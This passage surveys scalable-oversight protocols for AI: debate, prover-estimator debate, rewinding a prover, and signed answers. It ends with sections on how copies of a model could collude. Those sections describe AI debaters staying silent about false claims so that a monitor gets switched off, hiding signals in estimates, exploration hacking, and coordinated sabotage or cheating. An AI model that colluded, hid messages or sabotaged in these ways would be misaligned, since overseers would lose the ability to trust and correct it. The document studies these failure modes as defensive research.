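In the votes, *ρ* is the number of pieces in favour divided by the number that would have to fail to change the result. Splitting the 1,000 steps in half at each round doesn't make the argument more stable, because each split has a *ρ* of 2 and the ten values multiply to 1,024.

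If there are nine pieces of evidence and all are true, Bob loses more by lying than by being honest. Suppose the stakes are 1/4 for his first estimate, 1/2 for the comparison and 1 for the human verdict. An honest Bob agrees with Alice and loses 1/4. If he says her answer is certainly wrong, he avoids that loss, but if he then rates all nine pieces as true, he contradicts himself and loses 1/2. To stay consistent, he has to say that at least five of the nine are false, so his errors average at least 5/9. Alice picks the piece with the largest error, and he loses at least 5/9 on the human verdict.

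In general, an honest Alice earns at least 1/*ρᵈ*⁺¹ if her argument is stable and she knows the correct answer to every subclaim that comes up. An Alice who is right about only 80% of questions earns at most 80% of that amount on average, plus *η*. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked, but *η* has to be small compared with 1/*ρᵈ*⁺¹, and a smaller *η* means more work for Bob.

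Stability affects completeness but not soundness. The protocol may fail to reward Alice for a true but delicate argument, but it doesn't give her an incentive to lie. The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get particular questions wrong.

### Does the problem remain?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that their results leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In a reply, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol didn't solve the original examples and called the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

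Her objection is about completeness. A judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then has to ignore long honest arguments too. The hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and prover-estimator debate does this only when the honest argument is stable. An ordinary mathematical proof isn't stable, because one false step can ruin it.

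Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most questions or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She doubted that debaters always can, giving the example of a model that learns to translate without labelled examples and might know what a sentence means without having such an argument for it. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a mistake if there were one. Mathematicians often have this kind of knowledge about a proof, but nobody has it about the factors of RSA-2048. Irving agreed and said his team wanted datasets built to expose obfuscation and more experiments with people.

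Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two have similar knowledge and abilities, as copies of one model would. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't handle. Here it helps that copies are similar, provided Bob can use what Alice knows.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of the protocol's weaknesses and shows that another is hard to avoid. In this version, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim for the next round. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of her 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one at random, even if he knows nothing about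 the papers. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, he wins by pointing out that a single error would reverse the result.

Bob's chance of following a lie through *d* rounds is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With a *ρ* of 4 and five rounds, that is at least 1 in 1,024, even though the full tree of 99 subclaims per round has about 9.5 billion endpoints. Repeating the debate several thousand times would make Bob almost certain to catch Alice. The guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

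Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as an oracle. When the best way to break down a question has sensitivity *ρ* in each of *d* rounds, finding a false subclaim takes on the order of *ρᵈ* queries. For an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, *ρᵈ* is about 1,000, which supports Barnes's objection because cleverer debate rules can't remove the need to search. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires assuming something about how human judgements are structured.

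### Independent evidence

In the 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making arguments stable with a method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Wherever the argument relies on one human judgement, Alice finds several pieces of evidence for it and takes a majority vote. This construction, which the July 2026 revision no longer includes, shows how much a stable argument may depend on its evidence being independent.

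Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of nine is wrong only about 0.09% of the time. If all nine rely on the same faulty source, they are all wrong at once, and the vote fails 10% of the time however many pieces Alice adds. Checking pieces one at a time wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because each piece has a 10% error rate in both.

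Even a weak correlation between errors limits the benefit of more evidence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, which no specialist reviewed before it was published, applies a standard formula for the variance of correlated votes. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, even ten billion pieces of evidence reduce the variance of the vote no more than 100 independent pieces would.

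A fault that makes each piece of evidence wrong slightly more than half the time can do more damage than one that makes every piece wrong at once, which the post treats as the worst case. Suppose there is a very large number of pieces, each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.01. A fault that makes every piece wrong can be present only about 0.1% of the time without raising the correlation above 0.01. The subtler fault can be present about 0.6% of the time, and it still makes the majority vote wrong.

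Correlated evidence threatens safety as well as usefulness. The majority vote replaces the original question with the question of what most of the evidence supports. If the evidence shares a fault, even an honest debate about the new question gives the wrong answer to the original one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, so the judge needs some other reason to believe it is. The judge has less reason to believe this when the evidence comes from a single model, or from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

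## Theorems for a single prover nobody trusts

Debate protects the judge only if one debater argues for the truth and can find the other's mistakes. A judge doesn't need an honest debater if the result would still hold despite a few wrong judgements, or if someone trustworthy signs every judgement the result depends on. In general, though, questioning a single prover saves the judge almost no work.

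### The limit for one prover

Suppose a computation uses a person's answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and its result is the parity of the number of "yes" answers (odd or even). Changing any one answer changes the result. The true number is even, but the prover claims it is odd.

To lie well, the prover picks one of the million questions at random, pretends that the person gave the opposite answer, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do. Changing that one answer would make the number odd, so the prover's other claims are consistent with the lie. The verifier can detect it only by asking the person that question. If the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the conversation gives no clue about which question it is, so a verifier that asks 10,000 questions finds it 1% of the time.

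The verifier must find the changed question at least a third of the time to keep both kinds of error within the usual limit of 1/3. This takes about 333,000 questions, regardless of the number of rounds.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general version of this limit in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). For any time limit *t*, some computation of about *t* steps with access to a random oracle has no single-prover protocol in which the verifier queries the oracle far fewer than *t* times. This holds even if the verifier may spend much longer than *t* on other work.

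The result also holds if the guarantee only has to cover provers with limited computing power, so cryptography can't help in its usual way. Without an oracle, cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a computation of *t* steps in time polynomial in log *t*.

Chang and colleagues had already shown that a single prover can't prove some claims about exponentially many oracle answers. The newer limit applies to computations that the verifier could carry out itself, where the prover is only meant to save time. In a debate, Bob names the question whose answer Alice changed, and the judge asks the person that one question. With a single prover, nobody can name that question, so the protocol needs some other assumption.

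### Robust computations

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) assumes that the computation is *ε*-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. Parity tolerates no errors, but a vote among a million people that splits 60 to 40 is robust because reversing it takes about 100,000 wrong answers.

If a computation is 1%-robust, a prover that claims a false result has to lie about more than 1% of the answers. However many answers there are, a verifier that checks 459 of them at random will miss every lie less than 1% of the time, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.0099.

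The prover must not be able to choose its lies after seeing the checks. If the verifier asks what the person said to question 7,201, the prover can give the true answer and lie about the questions that the verifier doesn't check. The prover could send its whole list of answers first, but the verifier would then have to read a million entries and repeat the calculation that turns them into a result.

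Chen and colleagues instead use a known tool called an interactive proof of proximity. It lets a verifier read only a few entries of a long list and still distinguish a list that gives the claimed result from one that isn't close to any list that does. They apply this test to the true list of questions and answers. If the claim is false and the computation is robust, that list isn't close to any list that would make the claim true, so it fails the test.

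At the end of the test, the verifier needs roughly 1/*ε* entries of the true list. The prover supplies them, and the verifier confirms each answer by asking the person the same question. The verifier must also check that the computation asks those questions. If the input determines all the questions, this check involves no human judgement, and an ordinary interactive proof is enough.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

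Suppose an AI system reviewing research asks a person which of 1,000 studies are relevant, then asks follow-up questions about the relevant ones. The follow-up questions depend on the person's answers, so an ordinary interactive proof can't confirm them.

A second proximity proof can show that the follow-up questions fit some list of first answers close to the true one. But many lists are that close, and each may lead to different follow-up questions, so the prover could switch between lists depending on which follow-up question the verifier checks.

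To prevent this, the prover begins by sending a checksum for each set of answers, a short number computed from the whole list. For example, if at most one of the 1,000 answers about relevance may be wrong, the prover adds up the positions of all the "yes" answers and sends the remainder after dividing by 2,000. Two different lists that are each within one change of the true list differ in one or two places. Their totals therefore differ by at least 1 and at most 1,999, so their remainders can't match, and the prover can defend at most one list.

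The checksums in the actual protocol come from error-correcting codes, and they get longer as the number of permitted errors grows. Each further level of follow-up questions also needs its own proximity proof, which adds rounds.

The table shows how the resources needed by the four protocols grow, ignoring logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the chosen level of security. The computation has an input of length *n*, uses *ℓ* oracle answers in *d* levels, and has a longest chain of dependent steps of length *D*.

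| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Rounds | Provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions follow from the input | 1/*ε* | *εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n* | *D* | All |
| Questions in *d* levels | *d*/*ε* | *d*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *dD* | All |
| Questions in any number of levels, with cryptography | 1/*ε* | 1/*ε* + *n* | A constant number | Those limited to polynomial time |
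| Oracle that follows a low-degree polynomial, with cryptography | 1 | *n* | log *n* | Those limited to polynomial time |

In the first two protocols, the verifier's work depends on *εℓ*, the number of wrong answers that the computation tolerates. For a million answers and an *ε* of 1%, this is 10,000. A computation that tolerates 1% of answers being wrong also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can run the protocol with *ε* set to 0.1%. It then asks roughly ten times as many questions, but the part of its work that depends on *εℓ* falls by a factor of ten.

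Cryptography removes the need for checksums and extra rounds. The prover condenses its list into a short fingerprint, using a hash function that makes it infeasible to find two lists with the same fingerprint. It then proves that the fingerprinted list gives the claimed result, and reveals the entries the verifier picks at random. Chen and colleagues use 2/*ε* checks, or 200 for a 1%-robust computation. These checks miss every lie up to 13% of the time, but the verifier can lower that rate by repeating the protocol.

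The guarantee holds only while the hash function remains secure. Guan and colleagues question whether oversight should rest on cryptographic assumptions now that AI is subjecting them to more scrutiny. They cite an October 2026 preprint that proposes a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much of today's encryption relies. The algorithm is conditional on AI-discovered results about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and it wouldn't by itself break hash functions.

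The last protocol in the table doesn't need robustness, so it works even for parity. However, the verifier must be able to query the oracle's polynomial at points that aren't real questions, the same requirement that made sumcheck fail for a human judge. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the verifier then needs a trusted source for the new values, and no person can supply them for their own judgement.

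### Rewinding the prover

An AI developer controls the machine that the prover runs on. The developer can save a model's state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the model has no memory of the question. Guan and colleagues use this to hold the prover to one list without checksums or cryptography:

1. The prover carries out the computation and prepares an encoded record of every step and every oracle answer, but doesn't send it.
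2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read an entry of the record, it restores that state and asks for that entry alone.
4. The verifier checks that the record is a correct calculation with the claimed result, then compares a random sample of its oracle answers with the oracle's own.

Like a consultant that starts afresh for each question, the prover then acts as a fixed table of answers, even if it makes up each answer when asked.

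The encoding deals with lies about the calculation. Robustness forces a dishonest prover to falsify many oracle answers, but a false step in the arithmetic could occur in just one place. So the prover writes its record in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of their entries. The verifier can then check the whole calculation by reading a small part of the encoding.

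In the clause-and-variable game, one rewindable model can play both provers. The verifier asks it for the values of the clause's three variables, restores it to its earlier state, and then asks for the value of the single variable. The model can't win more often than Carol and Dan could.

Two isolated provers can also imitate a rewindable prover, but less efficiently, because the second prover checks only one of the first prover's answers. Take a rewinding protocol in which the verifier asks 100 questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. Five repetitions bring that probability below 1%. Each run of the two-prover version is guaranteed to reject a false claim only with probability at least 1/150, so the verifier needs 689 repetitions to get below 1%.

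The main theorem covers *ε*-robust computations. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time in each run, even with unlimited computing power. The verifier asks the oracle roughly 1.8/*ε* questions per run, or 180 if *ε* is 1%. It must read the computation's description once in advance. After that, its running time depends on 1/*ε* and the lengths of the input and output, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically, even when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the saved state fixes all the answers at once.

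The guarantee fails if the prover can use any storage the verifier doesn't restore. A prover that could leave a note in a file could look up what the verifier had already asked and adapt its next answer. The saved state also has to include any random numbers the prover uses. For a language model without tools, restoring the state can just mean resending the conversation up to that point. An agent with files, email and web access has many more places to store information.

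### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the resources their protocol needs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. As the oracle, they used a small classifier trained to recognise a digit from only six of the image's nonzero pixels, which was correct 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether a majority of the outputs were a particular digit.

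They ran the protocol on 50 images, with 2⁸ to 2²⁶ guesses per image. In a typical computation, about 30% of the guesses would have had to change to reverse the result. At every size, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries for an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Running the largest computation directly would have taken 67,108,864 queries.

The saving in time was smaller, because the classifier's answers were already stored in a table and looking one up took a fraction of a nanosecond. With fewer than about seven million guesses, the verifier was slower than direct computation. At 2²⁶ guesses, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct computation, and the prover took about 60 times as long. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the number of queries would matter far more than these overheads.

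The verifier didn't need a prover for this task because, as Guan and colleagues point out, it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test computations did neither. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the vote wasn't close. The prover was an ordinary program whose resource use they measured, so the experiment gives no evidence about how a language model would try to cheat.

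In a second test, they compared rewinding with cryptography on a computation without an oracle. They took Flock, one of the fastest cryptographic proof systems, and replaced its fingerprints with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because they used a lower security setting. Rewinding can use a lower setting because the prover gets only one attempt per run, with the verifier watching, while a cheater who works alone against a cryptographic system can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

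### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces both the honest opponent and robustness with trust in whoever answers the questions. Each answer comes with a digital signature that covers both the question and the answer. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one.

The prover collects the oracle's signed answer to every question in the computation. It then proves that it holds a record in which the answers lead to the claimed result and every signature is valid. Checking such a record is an ordinary computation because it doesn't require asking the oracle anything. The verifier can therefore rely on a short cryptographic proof and never has to question the oracle.

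This works for parity. The prover can't change the result without altering one of the million answers, and it can't forge a signature for an altered answer. The guarantee relies on secure hash functions and holds only against provers that lack the computing power to break them.

The signer could be trusted hardware that runs a database or a model, a physician who signs medical judgements, or a laboratory that signs test results. The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the key secret. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that, without signatures, neither a single prover nor a debate can keep confidential data hidden in every computation that uses an oracle.

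Signatures save the verifier time, but they don't save the signer any. In a debate or a spot-checking protocol, an AI system could predict most of the human answers, and people would only have to supply the few that the judge checks. A prediction has no signature, so if a computation relies on a million human judgements, people have to make and sign all million. The method is better suited to databases and measurements, where signed answers already exist or take little effort to produce.

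Human signers also need to be consistent, because the theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. If a physician's answers varied, a prover could ask the same question several times and submit only the signed answer that helped its case.

### Which tasks are robust

Whether a single prover can replace a debate often depends on whether the task is robust. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, but questions that pool many judgements often are, unless the result is close.

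Many safety questions are instead about whether anything is wrong. Chen and colleagues begin with a model that writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and one is bad, the prover only has to lie about that one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference schedule with a single conflict. An organiser who checks one of its *J* requirements at random finds the conflict with probability 1/*J*. With 1,000 requirements, the organiser would have to check 990 different ones for a 99% chance of finding it.

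Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the contract, because the answers about any one passage make up only a thousandth of the total, however many people judge each passage. A prover can still hide a bad passage by lying about 0.1% of the answers. The same is true of any task where any one of many judgements can change the result.

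Redundancy can help when only a few judgements are critical. Suppose a research review first asks a person which of two definitions to use, and the answer determines the next 999 questions. A prover could misreport that one answer in 1,000 and report the rest truthfully, but the rest would be answers to the wrong questions. If the review instead asks about the definition in 101 different ways and takes the majority answer, the prover has to falsify at least 51 of 1,100 answers, or more than 4%, to change the definition.

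Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee from spot checks, which can tell a contract with no bad passages from one in which at least 1% are bad. That may be enough for grading a model's drafts during training, where a missed error slightly distorts one score, but not for deciding whether a program contains a backdoor, since an attacker may need only one bad line.

The checks also have to allow for human inconsistency because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a person accidentally gives a different answer 1% of the time when the verifier repeats a question. An honest prover then passes all 459 checks less than 1% of the time, by the same arithmetic used for a dishonest prover.

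The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but only if the computation tolerates many more wrong answers than the person gives by accident. For a 10%-robust computation, a dishonest prover would cause an average of about 50 mismatches in 459 checks, and an honest prover about five, so the verifier could easily tell them apart. For a 1%-robust computation, the dishonest prover would cause only about nine, which would make this much harder.

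The protocols of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, even if the computation is too long for the verifier to carry out. A developer might be able to describe a literature review as a procedure that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Nobody can write such a description for a task that people don't know how to do, and Chen and colleagues list checking such tasks as an open problem.

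## Which guarantees survive coordination between copies of a model

Copies of one network can give matching answers without exchanging a message. That alone doesn't invalidate the theorems on isolated provers, which already allow the provers to agree on any plan in advance. Debate is more vulnerable to such coordination, because it protects the judge only if at least one debater contests false claims.

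### What coordination does to each protocol

Suppose Carol and Dan, the provers in the clause-and-variable game, are two copies of one model. Carol can work out how Dan would answer any question, because she would answer it the same way. But she can't tell which question he received, so unless it leaks to her, she is no better off than a prover who had agreed with him on all their answers beforehand.

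Copies could also guess each other's questions. The theorems assume that the verifier chooses questions by flipping fair coins. If a developer instead has another copy of the same network write the questions, Carol may be able to predict what Dan was asked. The developer can avoid this by using a random number generator to choose the questions.

A rewound prover can in effect coordinate with itself by planning ahead, but this doesn't help it unless it keeps some memory of the questions it has already answered.

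In a public debate, Bob reads everything Alice writes, so there is nothing to leak. The danger is that he sees a false step and doesn't object, because the judge in these protocols checks only the steps that somebody objects to.

Debaters who coordinate can also exploit how doubly-efficient debate handles steps that depend on chance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the debate uses the fractional part of the sum. One honest contribution is enough to make the result random. Suppose Alice truthfully reports that a step should come out "yes" 30% of the time, so the debate returns "yes" whenever the combined number is at most 0.3. If both sides always supply 0.1, the combined number is 0.2 and the step always comes out "yes". A judge who checked Alice's 30% would still find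 it correct. Having the judge draw the numbers would prevent this.

Cross-examination requires that Bob name a false clause and that Alice's copies not know one another's questions. Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to try to score well. If he instead rates a false claim as certain and rates its parts to match, and Alice says each rating is about right, comparing the rounds will not show that the claim is false.

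Prover-estimator debate can also fail without coordination, when the pieces of evidence behind an honest argument share a fault. In a comment on the protocol, Irving explains that it also requires Alice to know the answers to the claims she makes. Otherwise she could rewrite any question as a polynomial over a finite field, which always provides plenty of independent evidence, but she may have no way to evaluate it.

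| Protocol | What it tolerates | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated provers | Shared weights, and any plan or random numbers agreed in advance | A prover learns another's question |
| Rewinding one prover | Any plan made before the saved state | Memory outside the saved state |
| Public debate | Shared weights, and debaters who read everything | Neither debater contests a false claim |
| Debate with cross-examination | Messages between the two opponents | The opponent lets a false claim pass, or a debater's copies learn one another's questions |
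| Prover-estimator debate | A false argument whose flaw neither side can find | The estimator goes along with a false claim, or the evidence shares a fault |
| Signed answers | Any plan among the provers | The signer signs false answers or loses the key |

The table assumes that each protocol's other conditions are met, such as a robust computation for rewinding and debaters who can find the flaw in a public debate.

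### A zero-sum score in a larger game

A debate's score is zero-sum because one debater gains exactly what the other loses, but the debaters may care about more than the score. At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany led Austria 1–0 after ten minutes, a result that would send both teams through and eliminate Algeria. Neither side made much effort to score again, and Austria advanced despite losing the match.

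Suppose Alice makes a false claim that Bob can expose. Bob gains 1 if he exposes it and loses 1 if he lets it pass. He also values the claim's acceptance at *v*, perhaps because it would lead the developer to switch off a monitor that Bob doesn't want.

| Bob's choice | Score | Value of acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay silent | −1 | *v* | *v* − 1 |

Bob does better by staying silent when *v* exceeds 2. If Alice values acceptance as much as he does, she gets −1 when he exposes her and *v* + 1 when he stays silent. Their combined total is 0 if he exposes her and 2*v* if he stays silent, so the pair gains from his silence whenever *v* is positive, even when *v* is below 2 and Bob alone would do better by exposing her.

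The threshold stays at 2 even if Bob isn't sure of convincing the judge. If an objection succeeds with probability *q*, objecting improves his total by *q*(2 − *v*) on average. But against an obfuscated argument with one false step in 1,000, *q* is 1/1,000, and an entirely honest Bob gains an average of only 0.002 by picking a step and objecting to it. Even a slight disincentive to object would keep him quiet, so silence about a hard argument is poor evidence of collusion.

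Holland and colleagues write the general form as a task score plus a weight times a hidden aim. They consider debaters that keep their task score above a required level and use any remaining freedom to pursue the hidden aim. For Bob, this could mean contesting nearly everything. If *v* exceeds 2 for only one claim in 1,000, staying silent about those claims lowers his average score by 0.002 per debate, which a developer watching his win rate would probably never notice.

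In the case that Holland and colleagues work out, no false claim has to pass. Alice reports probabilities, and the judge's check allows for small errors, so she can shade her estimates up or down to carry information about something unrelated to the question. In the published protocol, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, when the final answer is least sensitive to human judgement (*K* = 1). Each estimate reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

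Holland and colleagues measure what the judge's view of the debate reveals. Another copy of Alice with access to the same transcript could presumably read the signal too, which would make honest-looking estimates a source of leakage. To counter this, they look for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This reduces the leakage but gives the judge more work, and they don't claim that it stops the leakage completely.

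### Cooperating without messages

Game theorists have described several ways for players to cooperate without talking. Each has different requirements, and copies of a network meet only some of them.

Two debaters who meet many times can collude by letting each other's false claims pass. If the developer assigns the roles at random for each debate, wins and losses cancel out, and the arrangement is worth *v* per debate to each debater, compared with 0 if they always expose each other. Bob can gain 2 − *v* today by breaking the arrangement, but he then loses *v* in every later debate. The arrangement holds if *v* times the number of debates he expects, counting this one, is at least 2. If *v* is only 0.1, 20 debates are enough. The debaters have to remember past debates and recognise each other. There must also be no known last debate, because Bob would lose nothing by exposing Alice in it.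 Alice would expect that and break the arrangement one debate earlier, and so on back to the first debate.

**Focal points.** The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a time or place. Many chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. Debaters could use a focal point like this to settle on which claims to leave unchallenged, such as any claim about the monitoring of AI systems. A focal point would help them pick the same claims, but it wouldn't give a debater who would rather win a reason to stay silent.

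**Superrationality.** In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each should choose whatever is best if everyone chooses it. Such players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. He tested this on 20 friends, each of whom made one choice that was played against each of the others' choices. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

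This way of reasoning lowers the threshold for silence. A debater that treats its decision as settling what every copy does would compare rules, such as "stay silent when the other side lies", rather than single debates. With random roles, the scores cancel and the rule is worth *v*, so the debater would stay silent whenever *v* is above 0. A debater that considers only the current debate would stay silent only if *v* is above 2.

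**Program equilibrium.** Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if each can read the other. The program "cooperate if the other program's text is identical to mine, otherwise defect" cooperates with its copy, and when both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. This requires each player to see the program the other is actually running and to be bound by its own.

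| Route | What it requires | Two copies in training | Two copies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Memory, a recognisable partner and no known last debate | Usually no memory from one debate to the next | Only if they keep notes or have a long series of exchanges |
| Focal points | The same idea of the obvious choice, and a wish to match | Same idea, but the score penalises silence | Same idea, with the wish depending on their goals |
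| Superrationality | Awareness that the other reasons alike, and a decision made as if for both | Similar reasoning, but each side's score depends on its own moves | Similar reasoning, if they know they are copies |
| Program equilibrium | Sight of the other's program, and no way to depart from one's own | Rarely | Only with access to the model's files |

Copies come closest to meeting the requirements for focal points and superrationality, because both depend on similarity. They are further from meeting those for program equilibrium than their identical weights suggest. A model normally can't inspect its own weights or its opponent's, and it must rely on the developer to tell it who the opponent is. The two debaters also receive different instructions, so a rule that compared both weights and instructions would find a mismatch.

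In training, unlike in use, the score changes the weights, while *v* does not directly affect the update. Let *p* be the probability that Bob objects to some kind of false claim. His average score on such claims is 2*p* − 1, and in a simple model of reinforcement learning, the push towards objecting is proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*). This expression equals 0.5 if he objects half the time, and training will soon make him object more. If he objects once in a million debates, it is only about 0.000002, because training can reinforce only what a model tries.

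### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, then the developers reset the datacentre.

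The case rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with different weights.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued debate training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

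Collusion between debaters would mostly show up as a failure of the first claim. If Bob regularly leaves Alice's lies unchallenged, different weights would earn him a better score, so training hasn't reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues think the most likely cause of such a failure is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Their example is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning of them.

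The case therefore assumes an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards they have never tried for. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her score barely falls, he probably wasn't withholding strong objections. But the test could miss collusion if Bob keeps withholding them, so it would be more convincing with a fresh opponent. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust exploration guarantees. Even a good guarantee might not rule out silence that lowers a model's reward by 0.002 per debate, since the equilibrium is only approximate.

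The other main assumptions are that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, which in Buhl and colleagues' version requires stable arguments, and that human input usually rewards correct answers. In practice, a model would stand in for the human judges during training, and Buhl and colleagues note that it could collude with the system it is judging and misrepresent the humans. They hope to rule this out by showing that the stand-in isn't capable of scheming, which is easier to show because the stand-in doesn't have to be superhuman.

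Coordination threatens the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions. A run contains ten bad actions on average, and if errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But if ten runs build on one another's sabotage, they have about 100 bad actions in total. Errors may also cluster. A 1% error rate could mean that every action is bad in one run out of 100.

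Resetting the datacentre erases the agent's memory but doesn't change its weights. Buhl and colleagues say one way their argument could fail is that separate runs might "coordinate acausally" because they share an underlying system. Each run would do its part in a plan it expects the others to follow, without exchanging messages with them.

The same problem affects their final check, in which a version of the model debates the finished paper *n* times and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false result 20% of the time, ten debates would all miss it about once in ten million papers. But if the copies agree on which result not to challenge, ten debates are no more likely to catch it than one. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

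### Would the debaters side with each other?

In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), reports that Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Hotz thinks they would both defect, since each would want to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it. He traces their disagreement to whether future AIs will resemble formal systems or remain what he calls inscrutable weight matrices.

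Inscrutable weights would make it hard for two different networks to prove anything about each other, but they are less of an obstacle for copies. Tennenholtz's program only checks whether two texts are identical, and a computer can compare two files of weights without anyone understanding them. Hotz's argument is therefore stronger against an alliance between rival companies' models than against one between two copies.

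If training has given a model some aim of its own, its copy probably has that aim too, and the two might collude to pursue it because winning a debate may matter little by comparison. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026, though these agents could talk to one another. Guan and colleagues object more generally that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful, whereas oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model.

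However, training also shapes a debater's aims. A network rewarded from early on for exposing its own copies has had little chance to learn to protect them. Each time an objection works, the update favours objecting, whatever the network might have concluded about superrationality. An agreement to stay silent would also have to hold across a very large number of debates, and a debater that broke it would be rewarded.

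This argument is persuasive for a model that enters debate training without a hidden aim and tries a wide range of objections. It is much weaker if the model already has such an aim and understands how training works, because the model can then avoid trying the objections that training would reinforce. It also weakens once the developer stops updating the weights, because losing a debate then no longer changes the model. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep training the agent while it is in use.

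Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight in August 2026 at the ILIAD III conference. According to the transcript gustaf (2026) published, Yudkowsky began by saying he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving doesn't consider opposed rewards a proven solution. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that nobody can currently prove that any scalable oversight method would work at scale, even in a toy setting. He thinks the result could depend on where the model starts. A model close enough to good behaviour could move closer as it helps to supervise itself, while another could drift further away.

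Irving also described how a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent and becomes bad at Go. Similarly, if Alice's opponent never contested certain lies, she would learn to rely on them, even if she did not plan to collude.

### Making coordination harder

One remedy is to have models from different families debate each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion is easier among agents that are alike, meet repeatedly and have aligned objectives. Agents fine-tuned from a single model are more likely to converge on the same focal point, so the paper recommends mixing architectures, training methods and developers.

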